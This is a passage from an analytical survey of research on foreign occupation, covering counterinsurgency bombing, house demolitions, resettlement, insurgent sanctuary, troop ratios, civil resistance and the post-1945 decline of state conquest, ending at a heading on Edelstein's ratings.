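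Dell and Querubin (2017), in *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention*, make the same criticism and use a better method. From late in the war, a computer combined the answers to 169 questions into a security score from 1 to 5 for each hamlet, then rounded the score before printing it. A hamlet that scored 3.49 was printed as a 3 and one that scored 3.51 as a 4, although they were almost equally secure. The air force used the rounded scores when planning strikes, so hamlets just below a cutoff were significantly more likely to be bombed. This is a regression discontinuity design like Ferwerda and Miller's in France, except that the cutoff is a score instead of a line on a map.

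Dell and Querubin found that hamlets on either side of the cutoffs had been similar before they received their scores. They also found no effect during a trial in 1969, when the computer calculated scores but nobody distributed them. These checks make it unlikely that the hamlets just below the cutoffs were already deteriorating.

The table gives the estimated effects of going from no bombing to the average amount.

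| Outcome | Change in probability |
|---|---|
| Village has a Viet Cong guerrilla squad | +27 points |
| Viet Cong political organization is active | +25 points |
| Viet Cong attack local forces, officials or civilians | +9 points |
| Local government collects taxes | −25 points |
| Residents have access to a primary school | −16 points |

Only 38 percent of observations recorded a guerrilla squad, so a 27-point increase is very large. There was little sign that bombing one village made its neighbors safer, which suggests that the Viet Cong gained strength overall rather than just moving existing fighters.

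Dell and Querubin also compared hamlets near the boundary between two military regions. The US Army relied heavily on firepower in its region, while the Marines put more effort into living in villages and running development programs in theirs. The Viet Cong attacked hamlets just inside the Marines' region less often, and people there had more favorable views of the United States and the South Vietnamese government. This comparison is weaker because the Army and the Marines also differed in other ways. It also can't show whether the Marines' approach was better than leaving the villages alone.

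### House demolitions in the West Bank and Gaza

*Counter-Suicide-Terrorism* (Benmelech, Berrebi and Klor, 2015) compares two policies that Israel used during the second Palestinian uprising. In punitive demolitions, the army destroyed or sealed the homes of suicide attackers and of people it accused of involvement in other attacks. In precautionary demolitions, it destroyed houses because of their location, such as those snipers might fire from, regardless of what the owners had done.

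The study covers September 2000 to December 2005, though its data on precautionary demolitions begin only in 2004. It examines how the number of suicide attackers from each district changed in the month after a demolition, accounting for lasting differences between districts and for events that affected all of them. A one-standard-deviation increase in punitive demolitions reduced the number of attackers from an average district by 11.7 percent, while a one-standard-deviation increase in precautionary demolitions raised it by 48.7 percent.

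The two percentages correspond to different numbers of houses, because each policy has its own standard deviation. The opposite directions of the effects are more informative, and they fit Kalyvas's theory, since people could act to avoid a punitive demolition but not a precautionary one. Israeli officials cited cases in which relatives had contacted the army to stop an attack and save their house.

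Punitive demolitions are hard to classify as selective violence. Benmelech and colleagues call them selective because they target known offenders, but a suicide attacker is already dead, and his family loses its home. By Kalyvas's definition, this is punishment for belonging to a group, even if the group is only a household. Human rights organizations have challenged the policy in Israel's Supreme Court, arguing that it is a war crime because it punishes people for what others did.

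The 2010 version of *Counter-Suicide-Terrorism* reported that the deterrent effect also faded with time and distance. The authors acknowledge that the policy may have increased other kinds of attack, so it could have reduced suicide bombings without reducing violence overall.

### Moving the population

An occupier that can't identify insurgents may instead move civilians away from them. *A Cross-National Analysis of Forced Population Resettlement in Counterinsurgency Campaigns* (Böhmelt, Dworschak and colleagues, 2020) examined 135 insurgencies since 1945 and found that governments forcibly moved civilians in 48 of them. In Uganda, the army moved up to two million people into "protected villages" to cut them off from the Lord's Resistance Army, a rebel group, although only a small minority of them had any direct connection with it.

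Foreign occupiers used resettlement in 17 of their 33 campaigns, and other governments used it in 31 of 102. After accounting for factors such as terrain, trade and the size of the army, the predicted probability of resettlement was 61 percent for a foreign occupier and 23 percent for other governments. Böhmelt and colleagues attribute the difference to occupiers knowing less about local people and having more trouble persuading them to talk. Resettlement was also more likely when insurgents had help or sanctuary abroad, but that result was barely statistically significant.

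These figures show when governments resort to resettlement, but not whether it helps them win. Resettlement could work even if it infuriates people, because it physically prevents them from feeding and hiding guerrillas. In the Vietnamese province of Dinh Tuong, heavy shelling drove people into government camps and deprived the Viet Cong of much of their local support. Lyall quotes an insurgent there who said that people hated the Americans but were also frightened. Air strikes don't seem to have typically displaced people in this way, since Dell and Querubin found that bombing caused little migration.

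### Whether the studies conflict

Different time spans don't explain why Lyall's results differ from those of Kocher and his co-authors. Lyall followed villages for ninety days after a strike, and Kocher's Vietnam study covered a similar period, comparing bombing in September with control in December.

The two studies measured different things. Kocher and colleagues point out that a village with few attacks may be firmly under insurgent control, since insurgents have little reason to attack a place they already hold. A fall in attacks could therefore mean that the insurgents had taken control. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Dell and Querubin found that bombing increased both attacks and Viet Cong control.

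The insurgents probably mattered more. Chechen groups were small, mostly organized by village, and losing. By one estimate, their numbers fell from more than 10,000 at the start of the war to between 500 and 750 by 2005. The Viet Cong had a national organization and the support of North Vietnam. A villager who wanted revenge or protection was therefore much more likely to get it by joining the insurgents in Vietnam than in Chechnya. In the earlier calculation, this means the same shell would produce fewer recruits in Chechnya. This also fits Kalyvas's exception for very unequal conflicts, but with only two countries to compare, other differences between them could explain the different results.

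The amount of violence may matter too. Zhukov studied Chechnya from 2000 to 2012 and checked the results against data from 71 other countries. According to Inkstick's *A Desert Called Peace Part II*, the study suggests that a government does worst when it represses enough to anger people but not enough to stop the rebels from escalating. Firepower alone doesn't guarantee that the rebels will stop. The United States dropped about 500 pounds of explosives for every resident of South Vietnam, and the bombing still strengthened the insurgents.

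The evidence from Vietnam is the strongest, because Dell and Querubin's method depends least on assumptions about why the military chose its targets. Lyall's result is credible for the villages and months he studied. Together, the studies suggest that indiscriminate violence tends to backfire when civilians can turn to a capable insurgency and may reduce attacks, at least for a while, when they can't. An occupier facing an organized resistance with foreign support is closer to the first situation, and is also the kind most likely to lack the information needed for selective violence.

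None of these studies tests Weisiger's claim that brutality works if it comes early enough. The Vietnamese evidence comes from years into the war. Lyall's data begin in June 2000, soon after the Chechens had switched to guerrilla tactics, but his main result is an average over more than five years. Comparing the earliest strikes with the latest could help, but the insurgents were much weaker by the end, so any difference might have little to do with timing.

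## How time, troops and foreign sanctuary affect insurgencies against occupiers

North Vietnam, China and the Soviet Union backed the Viet Cong, while the Chechens had no comparable backer. In *How Insurgencies End* (2010), a RAND study, Ben Connable and Martin Libicki examined how much such backing matters. Their researchers rated 89 insurgencies, nearly all since the Second World War, on outcome, length, foreign support and many other features. Governments won 28 and insurgents 26, while 19 had mixed outcomes and 16 were still going on.

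Insurgents won 36 percent of the finished wars on the RAND list, compared with 11 percent of the irregular wars in Balcells and Kalyvas's data. Part of the gap probably comes from the choice of cases. The RAND list includes anticolonial wars, which rebels usually won, and wars such as China's, which ended in large conventional battles.

### How long insurgencies last

The median insurgency lasted about ten years, somewhat longer than most of the successful occupations on Edelstein's list. The table shows the outcomes of the finished wars by duration.

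| Wars lasting at least | Government won | Mixed outcome | Insurgents won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any length | 28 | 19 | 26 |
| 10 years | 17 | 7 | 13 |
| 16 years | 7 | 3 | 4 |
| 20 years | 7 | 2 | 3 |

Connable and Libicki found that governments won a slightly larger share of the longer wars, so they found no support for the view, held by many writers on guerrilla war, that insurgents win if they can hold out. But only twelve of the finished wars lasted twenty years, and holding out may work better against an occupier, which can go home. Connable and Libicki also found that foreign backers of a government were chronically impatient.

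The ten-year median also excludes 51 conflicts from a longer original list, many of which were judged closer to coups or civil disturbances. All but nine of the 51 ended within six years. Including them would lower the median to about six years or less, so an occupier facing its first armed bands shouldn't assume that a decade of war is coming.

Governments that lose to insurgents tend to collapse suddenly. In the summer of 1958, Cuba's army of 30,000 to 40,000 failed to destroy about 300 full-time guerrillas. Soldiers and officers began to desert, and Fulgencio Batista's government had fallen by New Year's Day. The Afghan government collapsed even faster in 2021. Governments tend to win slowly, because a losing insurgency usually fades and may come back. Peru defeated the Shining Path, a Maoist group, in 1992, but the group was fighting again about ten years later.

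### Wars against foreign rulers

Most of the 89 insurgencies were civil wars. The study has no separate category for occupations, but it has one for colonial governments, which won two wars and lost six, with one unfinished. The government victories in the table of these figures mistakenly add up to 31 instead of 28, but the colonial results are easy to check. Britain won in Malaya and Kenya, and rebels won in Indochina, Algeria, Angola, Mozambique, Guinea-Bissau and Namibia. By the study's dates, these eight wars lasted a median of twelve years.

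The rebels' goals also affected their chances. Rebels seeking majority rule or independence from a colonial power almost always won once their insurgency was well established, while those trying to break a region away from an existing state won only six of 26 finished wars. Connable and Libicki attribute the difference to postwar opinion, which turned against colonial rule but treated existing borders as permanent. If they are right, rebels against a conqueror have better prospects when other governments refuse to accept the conquest.

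The closest match to a modern occupation is a war in which foreign troops or aircraft fight on the side of a local government. Of the 21 wars of this kind, the government won four, lost five and had a mixed result in eight, and four were unfinished. Governments with no significant foreign help won 22 of their 48 finished wars and lost 17. Governments with foreign forces therefore won outright less often and had mixed results more often, but lost about as often. Governments that are already losing are more likely to ask for foreign forces, so this comparison doesn't show that the forces were useless.

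The study also shows how hard it is to predict the outcome of a particular war. Its statistical model implied that governments would win 14 of the 16 unfinished insurgencies and reach a mixed outcome in the other two, but the Taliban won the war in Afghanistan, which was one of the 16.

### How a border protects rebels

A sanctuary is territory across a border where insurgents can rest, train and be supplied. In *Rebels without Borders* (2009), the political scientist Idean Salehyan argues that borders restrain governments more than rebels. Rebels can slip across in small groups, but an army that follows them violates another country's sovereignty and may start a second war, so the government has to wait for them to return. This makes wars longer, because rebels can keep fighting even if the government is strong enough to destroy them at home. They can also reject a peace offer more safely,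 since they aren't under the government's control while they negotiate.

After American and allied Afghan forces defeated the Taliban in 2001, the survivors retreated to the Pakistani city of Quetta and the tribal areas along the border. By 2006 they had recovered enough to seize several districts in southern Afghanistan. Their leaders stayed in Pakistan and quickly replaced commanders who were killed or captured.

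Attacking a sanctuary can lead the host country to back the insurgents, as happened during Egypt's intervention in North Yemen. In 1962, Egypt sent troops to protect a new republican government from supporters of the deposed king, who had turned to neighboring Saudi Arabia for help. The Saudis held back at first. Then the Egyptian air force began bombing across the border, and in April 1963 Saudi Arabia started to finance the royalists. Egypt sent at least 40,000 soldiers, lost more than 25,000 during the war, and never defeated the insurgents. The two Yemeni sides eventually agreed to share power.

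The next table shows how the finished wars in the RAND study ended, grouped by the kind of sanctuary and support the insurgents had. Each war appears once in the first three rows and once in the last four.

| Insurgents had | Insurgents won | Mixed outcome | Government won |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sanctuary | 3 | 5 | 13 |
| Sanctuary that the neighbor didn't want to give | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Sanctuary that the neighbor allowed | 20 | 10 | 12 |
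| No outside support | 1 | 4 | 12 |
| Support only from groups other than states | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Support from a state, which later ended | 2 | 7 | 8 |
| Support from a state, which lasted | 19 | 5 | 3 |

Insurgents did best when a state kept supporting them, winning 19 of 27 wars. They won only two of the 17 wars in which state support ended. RAND describes this as one of the study's most statistically robust findings, but warns that it is a correlation. Foreign governments may drop insurgents who are already losing. A group that wins quickly also gives its sponsor less time to lose interest, which makes lasting support look more effective than it is.

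Sanctuary seems to matter less by itself. A neighbor that welcomes insurgents often supplies them as well, and insurgents whose neighbor was too weak to keep them out did no better than average. When Connable and Libicki considered several factors together, state support was statistically significant and sanctuary fell just short of significance. An occupier may therefore gain more from persuading a neighbor to stop helping insurgents than from fencing off the neighbor's territory.

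### What closing a border has achieved

The Greek civil war is the best-known case of insurgents losing after a neighboring country closed its border to them. The communist insurgents had bases in Yugoslavia and Albania, and when the Greek army drove them out of the mountains, they crossed the border, regrouped and came back. The army grew from about 90,000 men in 1946 to nearly 200,000 in 1949, but it was still struggling at the end of 1948. In July 1949, the Yugoslav leader, Tito, closed his border to the insurgents because they had sided with the Soviet Union in its quarrel with him. Albania couldn't replace the supplies they lost, and the war was over by the end of the year.

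But the Greek insurgents were already on the defensive when Tito closed the Yugoslav border. They had switched from guerrilla warfare to holding ground, which suited an army that outnumbered them by about ten to one. The army also had a new commander and a good deal of American aid. Losing Yugoslavia probably hastened a defeat that was already likely. Tito chose to close the border, and the Greek government could not have closed it itself.

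France closed Algeria's border with Tunisia by force during its war against Algerian rebels, who regarded it as a foreign ruler. From 1957, an electrified fence, minefields and patrols cut the rebels inside Algeria off from their main bases. By 1960, only a few thousand insurgents were still operating there, and French forces had reached 500,000. France still gave up Algeria two years later. The fence helped defeat the rebels militarily, but it did nothing to make Algerians accept French rule or to make the French willing to keep maintaining it.

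Even when closing a foreign sanctuary weakens an insurgency, the effect may not last. In the 1980s, Malaysia agreed to deny sanctuary to Malay Muslim insurgents from southern Thailand, and within a few years their organizations had largely collapsed. The Thai government did little about the poverty and discrimination that people there complained of, and another insurgency began around 2001.

Losing a foreign backer can also ruin a government. The United States cut its troops in South Vietnam from more than 530,000 in 1968 to about 35,000 by 1972, and Congress then halved aid to the country between 1973 and 1974. By late 1974, a fifth of South Vietnam's air force couldn't fly for lack of fuel and spare parts, and its infantrymen were limited to 85 rounds of ammunition a day. After North Vietnam suffered heavy losses in 1972, China resupplied it, and it conquered the South in 1975.

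### Twenty troops for every thousand people

Military planners often say that controlling an insurgency takes 20 security personnel for every 1,000 inhabitants. The rule comes from a 1995 article by James Quinlivan, a RAND analyst, who compared the size of forces in past operations with the populations they had to control. He reasoned that troops have to protect the population, so the number needed should depend more on a country's population than on the number of rebels.

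In a country of 30 million people, the rule requires 600,000 personnel, including local soldiers and police. If all of them were foreign and each unit spent one year in three there, the occupier would need an army of 1.8 million. Few states could supply that, so most occupiers could meet the requirement only by recruiting local people or concentrating on part of the country. If the insurgency affects a region of only three million people, the rule requires 60,000 personnel.

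The evidence for the figure of 20 is thin. The Dupuy Institute's *Force Ratios and Counterinsurgency II* (2016) points out that Quinlivan relied on only 13 cases. Peter Krause, a political scientist whom RAND quotes, noted that just two of the successes, Malaya and Northern Ireland, had reached 20 per 1,000. Operations in postwar Germany, the Dominican Republic and the Indian state of Punjab had succeeded with fewer than ten, while France had exceeded 20 in Algeria and failed. A later study by John McGrath put the figure at 13.26 per 1,000, which would mean a force of about 400,000 in a country of 30 million.

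These ratios also change with the date chosen. Another RAND study counted more than 100 American troops per 1,000 inhabitants in the US sector of Germany after the war, but Krause listed Germany among the operations with fewer than ten. The figures probably differ because the Americans sent most of their soldiers home once it was clear that Germans weren't going to fight.

Iraq, which had nearly 30 million people by the late 2000s, shows how hard it is even to apply the rule. In March 2004, foreign and Iraqi forces totaled almost 400,000 on paper, more than 100,000 short of what the rule required. That total included 50,000 troops in Kuwait, nearly 74,000 Iraqi building guards, many of whom didn't turn up for work, and some police who existed only on the payroll. By 2007 the total had reached 610,000, enough to satisfy the rule, and violence fell dramatically. But in the same period almost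 100,000 Sunni Iraqis, many of them former insurgents, joined pro-government militias, so the fall in violence could be due to the larger force or to insurgents changing sides.

In 2011, the political scientist Jeffrey Friedman tested the 20-per-1,000 rule on 171 campaigns since the First World War. He found that larger forces tended to do somewhat better, but that 20 per 1,000 did not separate success from failure. Woodford's *Manpower and Counterinsurgency* (2016) likewise reports that recent studies generally find that more manpower is associated with success.

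The Dupuy Institute, an American military research organization, has put more emphasis on the number of troops per insurgent. Its *Insurgencies, Civil Conflicts, And Messy Endings* says that higher ratios went along with success in the institute's research. But Britain outnumbered the rebels in Cyprus by 110 to one and still lost, by one expert's reckoning, while Indonesia defeated an Islamist rebellion in the same decade without ever exceeding a ratio of three to one. Indonesia used villagers as guards and guides, which is harder for a foreign army to do.

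All of these studies have to simplify, and according to the Dupuy Institute's *Force Ratios and Counterinsurgency IV* (2016), they usually do so by using the highest annual number of troops and insurgents in each war. Those figures don't show whether the troops came before the fighting got worse or in response to it.

Troops may be most useful before an insurgency starts, but these studies can't show this because they include only places where one did. Bensahel (2006), in *Preventing Insurgencies After Major Combat Operations*, argues from the Iraqi case that an invader can reduce the risk of an insurgency by getting a formal surrender or peace settlement, keeping public order and rebuilding the local security forces. Japan had all three in 1945, if keeping its existing police counts as rebuilding the security forces.

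Who the soldiers are matters too. The Dupuy Institute summarizes research by George Frederick Willcoxon, a United Nations economist who studied 109 civil conflicts that had ended since 1970. Each additional soldier per 1,000 people in the national army lowered the risk of a return to war by about 7 percent, and UN peacekeepers also lowered the risk. The risk was almost three times as high where other foreign troops were present, though that may be because they went to the most dangerous places. Even so, 600,000 foreigners may not be able to do the work of 600,000 local soldiers and police.

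Winning also doesn't guarantee lasting stability. The institute counts 42 successes for the government side or intervening power among 83 insurgencies, interventions and stabilization operations since the Second World War. About a third of these successes didn't last, leaving roughly 28 lasting successes out of 83.

### Strikes and refusal to cooperate

People under occupation can also resist without weapons, by striking, working slowly, refusing to pay taxes or ignoring orders. How much this achieves depends on what the occupier needs from them. For example, a strike can stop an occupier from getting coal, but it can't force an army out of a mountain pass held only for its position.

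In January 1923, French and Belgian troops occupied the Ruhr, Germany's main industrial region, to collect overdue reparations in coal. The German government told workers and officials not to cooperate and paid the strikers' wages. The strikes made the occupation costly, as coal deliveries fell sharply and France had to bring in its own people to run the railways. But the German government was printing money to pay for the resistance, which worsened the country's hyperinflation. It ran out of money before France did and called off the resistance in September. The troops left in 1925, after an international settlement had reduced Germany's annual payments.

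Norwegian teachers did better with a narrower aim. In 1942, the collaborationist government of Vidkun Quisling ordered them to join a new Nazi-controlled union, and most refused. The authorities arrested about a thousand and sent hundreds to forced labor in the Arctic. The teachers held out, and Quisling dropped the plan. Their resistance protected the schools but did not weaken Germany's military hold on Norway, which lasted until 1945. In February 1941, Dutch workers in Amsterdam went on strike to protest the persecution of Jews. German forces crushed the strike within days, and it did not stop the deportations that followed.

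For more than three years, the Danish government ran Denmark under German supervision, so Germany needed few officials there. A wave of strikes and sabotage in August 1943 led Germany to demand harsh measures, including the death penalty for saboteurs. The Danish government refused and stopped functioning, and Germany had to do more of the governing itself.

Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan's *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011) compared 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006 and found that 53 percent of the nonviolent ones succeeded, against 26 percent of the violent ones. The advantage was much smaller for campaigns against occupation or for self-determination than for campaigns against a country's own rulers. One plausible reason is that a dictator depends on local soldiers and officials who may change sides, while an occupier can bring its own. The comparison may overstate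 the advantage of nonviolence, since people are more likely to take up arms where peaceful protest looks hopeless.

START's *Understanding Resilience in Anti-Occupation Resistance Movements* describes a University of Maryland project that aims to explain how movements survive arrests and killings long enough to have a chance of success, which success rates alone don't show. Its researchers, led by Louis Wasser, are updating and expanding data compiled by Chenoweth and others, covering campaigns against occupation from the end of the Second World War to 2020. They define resilience as the extent to which a movement can keep functioning and pursuing its aims under repression. They plan to compare movements that use violence, nonviolence or both, and to test whether those with a clear hierarchy are more resilient than looser ones.

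Connable and Libicki found that armed insurgents with a clear chain of command won more often than those organized as loose networks, with 20 victories in 49 finished wars compared with three in 17. The same may not be true of unarmed movements. An occupier can arrest the leaders of a strike more easily than capture guerrillas in the mountains, and the Norwegian teachers needed little central direction to refuse to join a union.

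## Why states are rarely annexed whole since 1945

Edelstein leaves annexations off his list of occupations because a conqueror who annexes a country means to stay. Before 1945, conquerors often took over whole states. Since then they have hardly ever taken over a whole state and kept it, though they have continued to seize small pieces of territory.

### How often states have died

The political scientist Tanisha Fazal (2022), in *The Return of Conquest?*, defines state death as a state's formal loss of control over its foreign policy to another state. Annexation is the clearest case, but some occupations also count. Fazal includes the American invasions of Afghanistan and Iraq, although the United States claimed no land in either country.

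Violent state death almost stopped after 1945, as Fazal found in *State Death in the International System* (2004). Between 1816 and 1945, a state disappeared every three years on average, and about a quarter of all states died violently. The world had only about a third as many states then as it has now, so at the same risk per state, about one would disappear each year today.

Knowt's study notes on *State Death in the International System* give a total of 50 state deaths among 202 states between 1816 and 2003, most of them violent. At a rate of one death every three years, about 43 would have occurred by 1945, leaving roughly seven in the following six decades, including any peaceful mergers. These figures are secondhand and should be treated as approximate.

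Fazal's main finding is that buffer states, which lie between two rivals, were significantly more likely than other states to lose their independence. Each rival fears that the other will take the country first, and neither can credibly promise to leave it alone. Austria, Prussia and Russia divided Poland among themselves between 1772 and 1795. Korea lay between Japan and its rivals China and Russia, and Japan fought both before annexing it.

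Military power did little to help states survive. This makes sense for buffer states, since few could have become strong enough to hold off two great powers. Lemke's *How States Die* uses a much broader definition of a state and also finds that strength is unrelated to state death.

Diplomatic recognition seems to have mattered more. In the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, African and Asian states that had only commercial treaties with the colonial powers were more likely to lose their independence than Latin American and Middle Eastern states that hosted their consulates and embassies. Britain, for example, signed treaties with Sindh, Nagpur and Punjab but never opened diplomatic missions there, and it later annexed all three. But embassies may not have protected the states that hosted them, since Britain had little reason to open one in a place it expected to conquer.

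### Replacing governments instead of taking land

Fazal attributes the change after 1945 mainly to a norm against taking territory by force. Woodrow Wilson promoted it after the First World War, though mostly for Europeans, and the UN Charter made it a rule in 1945. The Arab League and the Organization of African Unity adopted similar commitments. Some governments follow the norm because they want no more land, others because they fear punishment or think territorial disputes cause wars.

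She argues that the norm changed the form of aggression more than the amount. When the Soviet Union invaded Hungary in 1956, it installed a friendlier government but took no Hungarian land. Vietnam did much the same in Cambodia, though it claimed some disputed islands. A century earlier, the invaders might have annexed either country.

Soviet behavior gives this argument some support. Moscow annexed Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania in 1940, but after the war it left Poland and Hungary formally independent while controlling their governments. However, Moscow may have found it easier to work through obedient local communists than to rule directly. States had also been replacing foreign governments long before the norm against conquest existed, as Austria did in the Two Sicilies in 1821. And many of the governments that outsiders overthrew after 1945 were in no danger of annexation. The United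 States did not want to annex Guatemala, so its 1954 coup there was not a substitute for conquest.

The norm may also have had some bad effects. Fazal cites Boaz Atzili's argument that secure borders free the rulers of weak states from having to build an effective army or government. Mobutu Sese Seko, the dictator of Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of the Congo), could concentrate on enriching himself because no neighbor was likely to annex his country. Ann Hironaka adds that governments that can't take a neighbor's land sometimes prolong its civil war instead, as South Africa did in Angola in the 1980s.

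### The small conquests that continued

In *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945* (2020), Dan Altman accepts that attempts to conquer whole states became rare, but finds that attempts to take parts of states remained far more common than earlier studies had recognized. Before 1945, conquerors often started a war and then tried to occupy a large area. Since then, they have more often seized a small area quickly and tried to avoid a war, a strategy called a fait accompli. The areas they targeted increasingly had few inhabitants and no garrison.

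Small seizures of territory are a problem for Fazal's explanation. A norm against taking land by force should discourage them as well as large ones, but seizures of small, thinly populated and undefended places have not declined. Altman concludes that states still seek to change borders but avoid aggression likely to start a war. In his view, conquest changed because war declined, whereas Fazal thinks the norm helped reduce a certain kind of war.

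The strategy can start a war that the attacker did not expect. In 1982, Argentina's military government seized the Falkland Islands, a British territory with about 1,800 inhabitants and a few dozen marines. It expected Britain to protest but not to fight. Britain sent a fleet and retook the islands in a war that killed about 900 people, and the Argentine government soon fell. Miscalculations like this one started many of the wars since 1945, according to New Books Network's summary of Altman's *Taking Territory* (2026), a book that draws on 175 attempted conquests between 1918 and 2024.

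Altman and Lee (2022) argue in *Why Territorial Disputes Escalate* that the land's economic or ethnic value explains few of these seizures. They think people often take territory to be seen taking it, and they emphasize military officers who hope to advance their careers.

### Which explanation fits best

Besides the norm against conquest, the main explanations for the decline in large conquests are nuclear weapons, American power, nationalism and the falling value of land. Statistical models can show that states became safer after 1945, but they cannot easily separate the causes, because the first nuclear weapons, the UN Charter and American dominance all arrived at about the same time.

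Nuclear weapons gave the great powers a strong reason not to fight one another, and alliances extended some of that protection to other countries. But nuclear deterrence can't explain why states in Africa and South America, most of which had no nuclear protection, rarely tried to absorb one another. A nuclear arsenal can also protect a conqueror from outside intervention.

**American power** is hard to separate from the norm, because the United States did much to establish and enforce it. The legal scholar Monica Hakimi points out in Columbia Law School's *Professor Monica Hakimi on Territorial Conflict and International Law* that the United States has helped to preserve the territory of states it had no obligation to defend, such as Kuwait and Ukraine. It has not done so consistently. Indonesia invaded East Timor in December 1975, days after the territory declared independence from Portugal.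 The UN Security Council called on Indonesia to withdraw, but the United States kept supplying the Indonesian army, and Indonesia annexed the territory the next year.

Nationalism makes a conquered population hard to rule, which helps explain why conquerors now prefer places where few people live. But it had been growing since the early nineteenth century, so it does not explain why the sharp fall in whole-state conquest came after 1945.

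**The falling value of land** is also hard to reconcile with the timing, because trade only gradually gave countries a cheaper way to obtain one another's resources. Liberman's finding that ruthless conquerors could profit from industrial societies suggests that the gains from conquest had not disappeared by the 1940s. If land had stopped being worth taking, it would also be odd that states kept seizing places with hardly any economic value.

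Studies of how other governments react to conquest cast some doubt on the norm's effect. The Jerusalem Center, an Israeli think tank, summarizes research finding that the main UN bodies condemned fewer than a third of the conquests since 1945. Other countries openly accepted about as many, including China's takeover of Tibet and North Vietnam's of South Vietnam. The study infers that fear of condemnation doesn't explain why conquest became rare. But if governments attempted only the conquests they expected to get away with, the norm could have prevented the rest, and those that did happen would still have seldom been condemned.

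Evidence on which groups became safer is also mixed. Lemke compares recognized states with "territorial contenders," his term for a broader set of groups that control territory. PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo, reports that death rates after 1945 seem to have fallen more for the contenders than for the sovereign states. This is surprising because the norm is supposed to protect sovereign states most. PRIO still considers his findings more consistent with a world governed partly by rules than with one governed only by power.

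Altman's explanation fits the pattern best. Taking a whole country usually requires a war and then years of ruling an unwilling population, while taking an empty island may require neither. The norm against conquest probably still helps outsiders organize sanctions or military help for the victim, but it appears to be weak where no powerful state wants to enforce it.

### Kuwait in 1990

Iraq's invasion of Kuwait is the clearest case since 1945 of a state annexing another UN member and then losing it. Iraqi troops crossed the border on August 2, 1990. Saddam Hussein first set up a puppet government, but on August 8 he announced that Kuwait had become part of Iraq. The next day, the Security Council unanimously declared the annexation void. A US-led coalition drove the Iraqis out in early 1991.

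Fazal thinks the war reinforced the norm as well as restoring Kuwait. The timing complicates this, because the Security Council demanded a withdrawal on the day of the invasion and imposed sanctions on August 6, two days before Iraq annexed Kuwait. So other governments were already punishing Iraq when it had only replaced Kuwait's rulers, and they might well have fought even if Saddam had kept his puppet government.

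Kuwait also had a great deal of oil, and the United States worried that Saudi Arabia would be next. Neither was true of East Timor, and no coalition fought to free it. The same norm applied in both cases, so the difference in American interests better explains why Kuwait's annexation lasted seven months and East Timor's more than twenty years.

### Ukraine and the supposed return of conquest

Russia took Crimea from Ukraine in 2014 with almost no fighting. According to The Economist, this was the first large conquest in the standard war data since the late 1970s. The seizure was a fait accompli, but much bolder than most of those Altman describes, because Crimea had about two million inhabitants and Ukrainian troops were stationed there. In February 2022, Russia tried to seize Kyiv. That September it declared four more regions annexed, although it did not control all the land it claimed.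 In the UN General Assembly, 143 countries voted to condemn the move.

Almendron's *Putin is breaking 70 years of norms by invading Ukraine* describes Ukraine as a buffer state between Russia and NATO. The comparison with Poland is imperfect because Poland's neighbors each took part of its territory, whereas NATO countries have armed Ukraine and claim none of its land.

A few weeks into Russia's full invasion of Ukraine, Fazal pointed out that if Russia had installed a puppet government in Kyiv and left the borders alone, it would not have broken the norm against conquest. She also thought that accepting a small violation could do more damage in the long run than rejecting a large one, and that the weak Western response to the annexation of Crimea had probably encouraged Putin. Western governments had sent armies to Kuwait after Iraq invaded it, but they responded to the full invasion of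 Ukraine with sanctions and weapons and sent no armies. Russia was far stronger than Iraq had been and had nuclear weapons.

At the end of 2025, Russia held about a fifth of Ukraine. In late 2026 Ukraine still had its own government and foreign policy, so by Fazal's definition it had not died as a state. Whether other states recognize Russia's gains may now matter more to the norm against conquest than exactly where the fighting stops. In RealClearWorld's excerpt from *Conquest Is Back* (2025), Fazal described the norm as "now crumbling" and warned that recognition in particular could tempt other powers into wars of conquest.

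Other developments also suggest that the norm against annexation is weakening. The United States had been its main enforcer, but in 2025 Trump repeatedly talked about making Canada and Greenland part of the country. Hakimi thinks China now cares less about opposing annexation than about challenging American dominance.

It is too early to say that whole-state conquest has returned. Small conquests never stopped, and the attempt to subdue all of Ukraine failed with enormous losses. When US forces seized Maduro in January 2026, the US government talked of running Venezuela but did not annex it, which is the kind of intervention Fazal's theory predicts. A successful annexation of a whole UN member would be much stronger evidence of a return.

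### How often annexed states return

Fazal finds that about half of the states that have died violently since 1816 later came back, and that nationalist resistance was an important predictor of which ones did. The table lists some well-known annexations, which are not a representative sample. Poland's began before 1816, when Fazal's count starts.

| State | Annexed by | Period | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
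| Poland | Austria, Prussia and Russia | 1795–1918 | Returned when all three empires collapsed |
| Korea | Japan | 1910–45 | Returned, as two states, after Japan's defeat |
| Ethiopia | Italy | 1936–41 | Returned after a British-led campaign |
| Estonia | Soviet Union | 1940–91 (Germany held it in 1941–44) | Returned as the Soviet Union broke up |
| East Timor | Indonesia | 1976–99 | Voted for independence after Indonesia's dictator fell |
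| Punjab | Britain | From 1849 | Now divided between India and Pakistan |
| Two Sicilies | Sardinia | From 1860 | Became part of Italy |
| Hanover | Prussia | From 1866 | Became part of Germany |
| South Vietnam | North Vietnam | From 1975 | Became part of a unified Vietnam |

In every case here where a state regained independence, the conqueror had lost a war or was in political crisis. Poles rebelled against Russia in 1830 and 1863 and lost both times. Guerrillas in East Timor fought for more than two decades without driving the Indonesians out. Resistance may have kept the demand for independence alive, but it succeeded only when the conqueror weakened. Most of the states that did not regain independence were absorbed into a larger nation that many of their people came to regard as their own.

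Colonies followed a similar pattern. According to a review of Charles Butcher and Ryan Griffiths' *Before Colonization* in the Asian Review of Books, many states outside Europe, including Fiji and Cambodia, disappeared and then returned, usually when colonial rule ended. Others never returned. Dagestan, where Russia destroyed a state in 1859 at the end of the Murid War, is still part of Russia.

Fazal's figure of one half probably overstates how often annexed states return, because her definition of state death also covers occupations that were never meant to be permanent. Suppose that 20 of 40 dead states came back, but that ten of those 20 had only been occupied temporarily. Then only ten of the 30 states that conquerors meant to keep, or a third, would have returned.

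A conquest may have succeeded while it lasted even if the conquered state was later revived. Japan ruled Korea for 35 years, and the Soviet Union held Estonia for nearly half a century. Most of the officials who carried out those annexations died before they ended.

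## How far the numbers can be trusted

Fazal's estimate of how often dead states return depends on whether temporary occupations count as deaths. Success rates for occupations depend on similar choices about what to count. Edelstein's list is a good example because he rated only 24 cases and published every rating.

### Seven successes in 24

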